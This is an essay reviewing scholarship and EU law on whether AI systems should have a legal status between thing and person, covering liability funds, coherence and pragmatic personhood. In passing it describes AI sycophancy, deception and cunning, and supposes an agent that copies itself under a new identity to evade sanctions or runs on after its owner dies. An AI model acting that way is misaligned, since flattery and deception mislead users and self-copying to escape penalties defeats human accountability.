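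The characteristics include autonomy, learning from experience, adapting to a changing environment, pursuing goals and a degree of sociability. They also include sycophancy (a tendency to flatter or agree with users), as well as deception and cunning, which Mocanu and Walckiers regard as negative sides of rational behaviour. The two conclude that AI systems differ enough from passive things to deserve more than the legal status of a thing, but not the full status of any existing legal person.

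The list shows that AI systems are not passive, but neither are many of the things that the law classifies as things. A dog learns, pursues goals and can deceive its owner, yet it remains property under special rules. The characteristics therefore support AI-specific rules more clearly than a status outside the category of things.

Mocanu and Walckiers leave the list of goals open and want it filled in through democratic deliberation. Their only strong claim here is that collaborative deliberation has the best chance of producing fair options. Mocanu's 2021 proposal for negotiation had also emphasized procedure.

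Mocanu and Walckiers recommend two philosophical methods for working out the options. One is reflective equilibrium, which comes from John Rawls and means adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together. For example, a lawyer who thinks that only conscious beings can be legal persons, but also that companies are legal persons, has to change one of those beliefs. They want a "wide" equilibrium, which also takes in background theories, such as those about the social contract and about how law relates to other fields.

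Conceptual engineering means designing or revising a concept so that it serves a purpose better. Philosophers have begun to do this for AI, but Mocanu and Walckiers think lawyers have not. A lawyer could use it to draft a new legal status, then use reflective equilibrium to check whether the draft fits what the law already holds about companies, animals and people.

Neither method guarantees a single answer. Two lawyers who start with different convictions about machines may each reach a consistent view and still disagree. There is also no rule for weighing the criteria against each other. In a sense, this brings back the dispute between realism and formalism, since a realist would look at characteristics and a formalist at goals. Mocanu and Walckiers refused to choose between the two views in general, and they leave readers to work out the balance in each case.

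### The criteria applied to two systems

The next two applications are illustrations and do not come from the article, although it does mention credit scoring as an area where liability rules may have gaps.

A companion chatbot might remember its users' lives, adapt to their moods and tend to agree with them, but not buy or sell anything. Under the criteria, it would not get the power to make contracts, because none of its characteristics and no obvious goal calls for it. The criteria do support some special rules, because people can become attached to a chatbot in a way they would not to a spreadsheet. For example, a legislature might require the company to give users notice before shutting it down. On the wide definition, this rule would be part of the chatbot's legal status, even though the right to notice belongs to the user.

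It is much less clear what the law should do about the attachment itself. There is a case for protecting the relationship if the goal is to relieve loneliness, but a law meant to prevent dependence might try to loosen it, perhaps by making the chatbot remind users regularly that it is a machine. Sycophancy makes the choice harder. Mocanu and Walckiers count it among the traits that set AI systems apart from passive things, and the study they cite for it, by Cheng and colleagues, found that sycophantic AI makes people less inclined to act prosocially and more dependent. Sycophancy would then be a reason both to give the chatbot a status of its own and to distrust the relationship that the status is meant to reflect.

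A credit-scoring system is almost the opposite case. Suppose a bank uses one to score loan applicants. Applicants never interact with it and may not know it exists, so the relational approach hardly applies, yet its output can affect their lives more than a conversation with a chatbot would. Its characteristics are also modest, since it infers a score from data and perhaps updates itself. Its legal status therefore depends almost entirely on goals such as accuracy, equal treatment and explanations for rejected applicants. The bank can have duties to meet all of these goals while the system legally remains a thing.

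If the system had a compensation fund, applicants with a wrong score could claim from the fund without proving whose fault the error was. The system would then have one incident of a limited legal person. The goals support this change, but the characteristics hardly do, because the system is similar to the scoring formulas that banks have used for decades.

Whether the proposal passes depends on what "complementary" means. If a strong goal can make up for weak characteristics, the fund is acceptable, and a formula on paper could have a fund too. If a status needs support from both criteria, the fund fails for a reason that has nothing to do with the applicants. Mocanu and Walckiers could leave this choice to democratic deliberation, as they do with the list of goals. That would suit a legislature, which can take its time. But they also hope to help courts, and they expect difficult cases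 about AI to reach judges soon, quite possibly before any such deliberation.

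## Where other scholars and EU lawmakers disagree

The maker, the operator or an insurer can hold a fund to compensate victims of an AI system, so the system can legally remain a thing and need not own the fund itself. EU lawmakers have chosen roughly this approach, though the European Parliament once considered a different one.

### Does compensation need a new legal status?

In a resolution of February 2017, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider several ways of dealing with harm from robots, including a new legal status. It suggested, in a passage Mocanu quotes, that "at least the most sophisticated autonomous robots" might in the long run become "electronic persons" with a duty to make good any damage they cause. The resolution was only a recommendation, and no EU law has put the idea into effect.

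Novelli, Floridi and Sartor explain in *AI as Legal Persons* that the proposal was aimed at cases where a robot's own decision causes harm and nobody can reasonably hold its maker or operator responsible. Under ordinary fault rules, the victim might then have nobody to claim from, and making the robot an electronic person would at least give them a defendant.

Many experts signed an open letter against personhood for AI. Novelli and colleagues count 156 signatories from 14 countries, and Mocanu puts the number at almost 300. An expert group appointed by the Commission also rejected the idea. It preferred compulsory insurance and strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for high-risk systems. It also wanted operators to answer for harm when the system's logs were missing.

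In 2020 the European Parliament said that there was "no need" to give AI systems legal personality. One argument for this, which Mocanu quotes, is that civil liability requires "its bearer to have assets". If a court orders a robot to pay €40,000 and the robot owns nothing, the victim goes unpaid. Somebody would first have to give the robot money, and legislators would have to decide how the robot could own and spend it. The other argument is that the people and companies that build, sell and use the system can already be held liable for the harm.

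Joanna Bryson, Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made a stronger objection in 2017, warning that manufacturers could use "synthetic persons" as a shield, so that the machine took the blame while its makers kept the profits. Companies create a similar risk, which courts sometimes address by holding a company's owners liable. But Novelli and colleagues point out that company personhood also helps people invest and do business together, and a comparable benefit is harder to find for AI.

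How strong this objection is depends on whether the machine's liability replaces anyone else's. Suppose a delivery robot with a fund of €10,000 injures a cyclist, who loses €40,000 as a result. If only the robot is liable, the cyclist must bear €30,000 of that loss. If the maker stays liable for the rest, the cyclist is no worse off than if the robot were not liable, and the fund helps if the maker is bankrupt or can't be found. Vagelis Papakonstantinou and Paul de Hert, whom Mocanu cites, argue that personality for AI would increase liability. They could be right about a law that keeps the maker liable, while Bryson and colleagues could be right about one that makes only the robot liable.

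Mocanu criticises the 2020 resolution mainly for the liability rules it proposed instead. Operators of high-risk systems would be strictly liable, while operators of other systems would be liable only for fault, which would be presumed. According to Mocanu, only strict liability had applied before, so the change favoured operators and the AI industry. She finds this odd in a text that repeatedly warns of growing risks as humans lose control. She also asks how two tiers for operators would fit with producers' liability, which may not divide in the same way.

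These complaints are reasonable, but stricter rules for operators would address them without changing the legal status of AI systems. Mocanu's other criticism bears more directly on status. She calls it wishful thinking to assume that lawyers can always trace harm to an existing person, because production chains are complex and the chain of causation may break. A new status would help only if the system had money or insurance, and legislators could require the same insurance from whoever sells the system.

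EU law has since moved further towards treating AI as a product. The AI Act of 2024 puts duties on the companies that supply and use AI systems, but it is not a compensation scheme. The Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have helped victims by requiring companies to disclose evidence and by presuming a causal link in some cases. It withdrew the proposal in early 2025, as Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) note in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*

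The Product Liability Directive of 2024 expressly counts software as a product, so someone injured by a defective AI system can claim from the manufacturer without proving fault. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt the new rules into national law. The rules cover only products that reach the market after that date, so as of early December 2026 no court has decided a claim under them.

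The directive covers injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. It would help the cyclist if the robot was defective, but not the seller who loses €1 million to a trading program or a loan applicant whom a scoring system wrongly rejects. The seller and the applicant have to rely on contract law, national fault rules or discrimination law. Since the Commission dropped the liability directive, Mocanu's worry about victims is most convincing in these cases.

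The first years of claims should show whether AI needs a new legal status. If most unsuccessful claimants lose because they can't prove a defect, courts need better rules on evidence. If claimants often can't collect compensation because the responsible company has vanished or has no money, there is a case for compulsory funds or insurance. There would be little reason to make the AI system itself liable unless those measures also failed because there was nobody to hold the funds or policies.

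### Can the law hold a middle position?

Human rights lawyer Heather Alexander, philosopher Jonathan Simon and civil lawyer Frédéric Pinard think that a status between person and thing would probably make the law less coherent. They judge coherence by whether the law can "make sense as a whole", without contradictory or arbitrary rules. They see three options for an AI system: it can be an object, have a fictional person attached to it, or be a non-fictional person.

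A fictional person, such as a company, exists because the law creates it. Legislators can give it whatever rights suit them, and a court can dissolve it. The law recognises a non-fictional person, such as a human being, but does not create them. That person has rights the state may not take away, including the right to life and freedom from slavery. On this account, giving a company more rights cannot gradually turn it into a human being, because its rights come from a different source.

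This is a serious challenge to a gradient. Suppose a legislature gives a household robot some protection from cruelty, then the right to own things, then protection from being switched off. At some point the question may change from what is useful for people to what the robot deserves. Alexander and colleagues want lawmakers to face that change openly, which they might never have to do if they add rights in small steps.

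Alexander and colleagues' main historical example is slavery. They say that treating enslaved people as partly persons and partly objects produced extreme incoherence and ultimately war. The example is powerful for any being that may already have a claim to be free, but much weaker for a trading program. The worst thing about slavery was that it denied human beings the rights they were owed, not that it mixed legal categories, and a program without interests is owed no such rights.

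Mocanu also wants a coherent answer, but she thinks the division between persons and things is part of the problem, because it has excluded some people and fits infants and animals badly. The two sides therefore disagree about which system is coherent.

Alexander and colleagues say that the law everywhere treats animals as objects, whereas Mocanu observes that many European legal systems now explicitly exclude animals from the category of things. These systems don't define what animals are instead, and they mostly apply the rules for goods to them. Mocanu agrees with critics who call this change purely formal. The example therefore supports each side a little. A legal system can evidently function with a category that is neither person nor thing, but so far the category has had little practical effect.

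The two positions are closer than they first appear, since both leave room for the limited trading person. Alexander and colleagues object to mixing the two kinds of personhood, not to differences of degree within one kind. Lawmakers can give a fictional person many rights or only a few, so a partial status like that of an unregistered German company fits their category of fictional persons. Mocanu says that no legislature may take human rights away from human beings.

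Mocanu's approach would still differ in one way from that of Alexander and colleagues, because it lets the AI system itself have the legal status. For Alexander and colleagues, a fictional person has to be connected to a group of people, and this organisation is the person, rather than the program. They say the same about rivers, where the legal person is a body of humans with duties towards the river. The company without members that Bayern describes would be a hard case for them because it has no group of people behind it.

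They also disagree about timing. Mocanu and Walckiers think that AI systems already differ enough from passive things to deserve a different status. Alexander and colleagues would keep treating today's systems as objects, because they think calling them persons would cause more problems than it solved. One of their examples is copyright, where only legal persons can be authors. In June 2025 a US judge, in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, compared how the AI model Claude learns to how a human author learns, and suggested that its outputs might transform the works it had learned from. This comparison is awkward when the law treats Claude as an object that cannot be an author, but Alexander and colleagues think the awkwardness is tolerable for now.

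They go much further than Mocanu for some future systems with very human-like abilities, tentatively favouring full recognition as non-fictional persons, with rights that no state could withdraw. They base this on coherence rather than proof that such systems would be conscious. They argue that if people want to marry their robots or leave them an inheritance, the law will have difficulty treating the robots as objects.

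Court decisions offer some evidence on whether a middle position works. German judges have used partial legal capacity for decades, which suggests that a limited status can work for organisations. It would be more relevant to compare countries whose laws state that animals are not things with countries whose laws still class them as things. If judges in the first group contradicted each other more often in otherwise similar cases, that would support Alexander and colleagues. Mocanu would have a stronger case for new categories if those judges were more consistent, or if they protected animals better without confusing the rest of the law.

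### Should lawmakers take personhood apart for practical ends?

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues at Google DeepMind defend a more flexible version of the bundle in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They compare personhood with property, where someone can have the right to use land but not to sell it. Similarly, they think the law could make an AI agent liable to sanctions without giving it a vote, or let it make contracts without deciding whether it is conscious.

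Leibo and colleagues' central example is an agent that earns enough money to pay for its own servers. It keeps running after its owner dies, and years later it causes harm. They want the victim to be able to take legal action against the agent itself. The agent would need a stable identity, so people could find it, and money or insurance to pay for damage. A court could seize its funds or cancel its registration.

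Much of this is close to Mocanu's view, and Leibo and colleagues help with the difficulty of putting a general-purpose model in her register. They would instead register the agent, which they define as the combination of its history, data, tools and software, and deal separately with the company that supplies the underlying model. They leave aside the large question of whether suppliers, including their own employer, are already accountable, and simply assume that they are.

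Leibo and colleagues disagree with Mocanu about what should limit the choice of incidents. Mocanu and Walckiers consider both a system's characteristics and the community's goals. Leibo and colleagues ask which obligations would be useful to assign, and refuse to list qualities that would make an AI a person. An approach based only on usefulness needs some other protection against the limitless stretching that Mocanu worries about, particularly when companies and the public disagree about what is useful.

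Leibo and colleagues warn that a company can design a companion chatbot to seem dependent or vulnerable, and that its users may then demand legal protection for it. They suggest that any rule protecting the chatbot should come with rules against manipulation. Such rules would be a good addition to Mocanu and Walckiers's criteria, which don't cover cases where the company itself has produced the relationship the law is supposed to respect.

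The case for making ownerless agents persons is less convincing. Leibo and colleagues compare these agents to ships. Under maritime law, a victim can sue the ship itself, and a court can have it seized and sold when its owner is far away or hidden behind other companies. Leibo and colleagues take this to mean that the law treats the ship as a person. Alexander and colleagues think the rule only gives the court power over the property of absent people. If they are right, a court could perhaps seize an agent's money in the same way without the agent being a person.

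Leibo and colleagues also consider a simpler rule, that every AI agent must have a person or company as its owner or guardian. They think it would fail when the owner dies or hides. But when an owner dies, property usually passes to heirs or, if there are none, to the state. Hidden owners are a harder problem, but somebody who avoids registering as an owner will probably not register the agent as a person either. Leibo and colleagues suggest that companies supplying AI models could refuse to serve unregistered agents, but those companies could also refuse agents without a named owner. Neither check would stop somebody who runs a model on their own computers.

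Another difficulty with personhood, which Leibo and colleagues acknowledge, is that an agent facing a penalty could copy itself and start again under a new identity, much as a dishonest business closes and reopens under another name. They suggest permanent identities, deposits that the agent would forfeit, and records of which agent created which. All three would also help enforce an owner's liability.

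Novelli and colleagues are more cautious about whether AI will ever gain personhood. They distinguish a "singularist" view, on which a single right or duty is enough to make an entity a person, from a cluster view like Kurki's. Their version of the cluster view starts from the rights and duties of an adult human being and treats other persons as variations on that set, while Mocanu's colour comparison has no such standard case.

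They cite her 2022 article twice, first alongside Schirmer's work as an account of personhood as a spectrum, and again when they suggest that lawmakers could tailor "gradients" of status to a system's risk. Low-risk assistants might get some legal autonomy, and high-risk systems less. The argument from compensation supports giving high-risk systems more status, because dangerous systems cause the largest losses. Lawmakers could avoid this conflict by granting the incidents of legal personhood separately, so that a high-risk system could have a compensation fund but no power to make contracts.

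A commentary published online presents Mocanu as endorsing the earlier framework of Novelli, Bongiovanni and Sartor. Under that framework, the law would gradually recognise an AI system's contracts and limit its owners' liability to the resources they had committed to it. Mocanu's 2022 article doesn't support this reading. She cites their paper once, for the point that personhood can mean different things in different branches of law, and doesn't mention it in any of the 26 footnotes.

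The commentary, however, is about her 2025 chapter, "Degrees of AI Personhood". According to the commentary, she accepts a limited form of the framework in that chapter, with technical certification, assets set aside for the system and perhaps compulsory insurance. If that summary is accurate, her practical proposals have moved closer to those of Leibo and colleagues, who also want agents to have separate funds.

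Novelli and colleagues and Mocanu also agree that legislators matter more than judges here. Novelli and colleagues use Nadia Banteka's study of US cases, in which the most common condition for recognising an artificial person was a basis in statute (45%), followed by the right to sue and be sued (15%). The second condition is circular, because an entity normally has this right only once the law counts it as a person. Judges therefore have little basis for recognising an artificial person unless a legislature acts first, which supports Mocanu and Walckiers's preference for a status assigned in advance.

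In their 2024 draft, Novelli and colleagues expected the EU debate to stay mostly inactive for some years, partly because they saw no major technological change coming soon. AI agents have since become far more capable, so that reason has weakened. Novelli, Floridi and Sartor make the forecast more conditional in the version for the *Journal of Law and Society*, describing long stable periods that end quickly when changes in technology, legal theory and the social role of AI coincide.

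Whether lawmakers should use personhood for such practical ends depends largely on how common ownerless agents become. Regulators could count the cases in which an agent causes harm and nobody can find a responsible person within, say, a year. They could also test two groups of commercial agents, one with named owners and compulsory insurance, the other with registered identities and their own funds. If victims of the second group recovered more of their losses and fewer operators escaped liability, Leibo and colleagues would have a practical reason for personhood. If both groups did equally well, requiring named owners and insurance would be enough.
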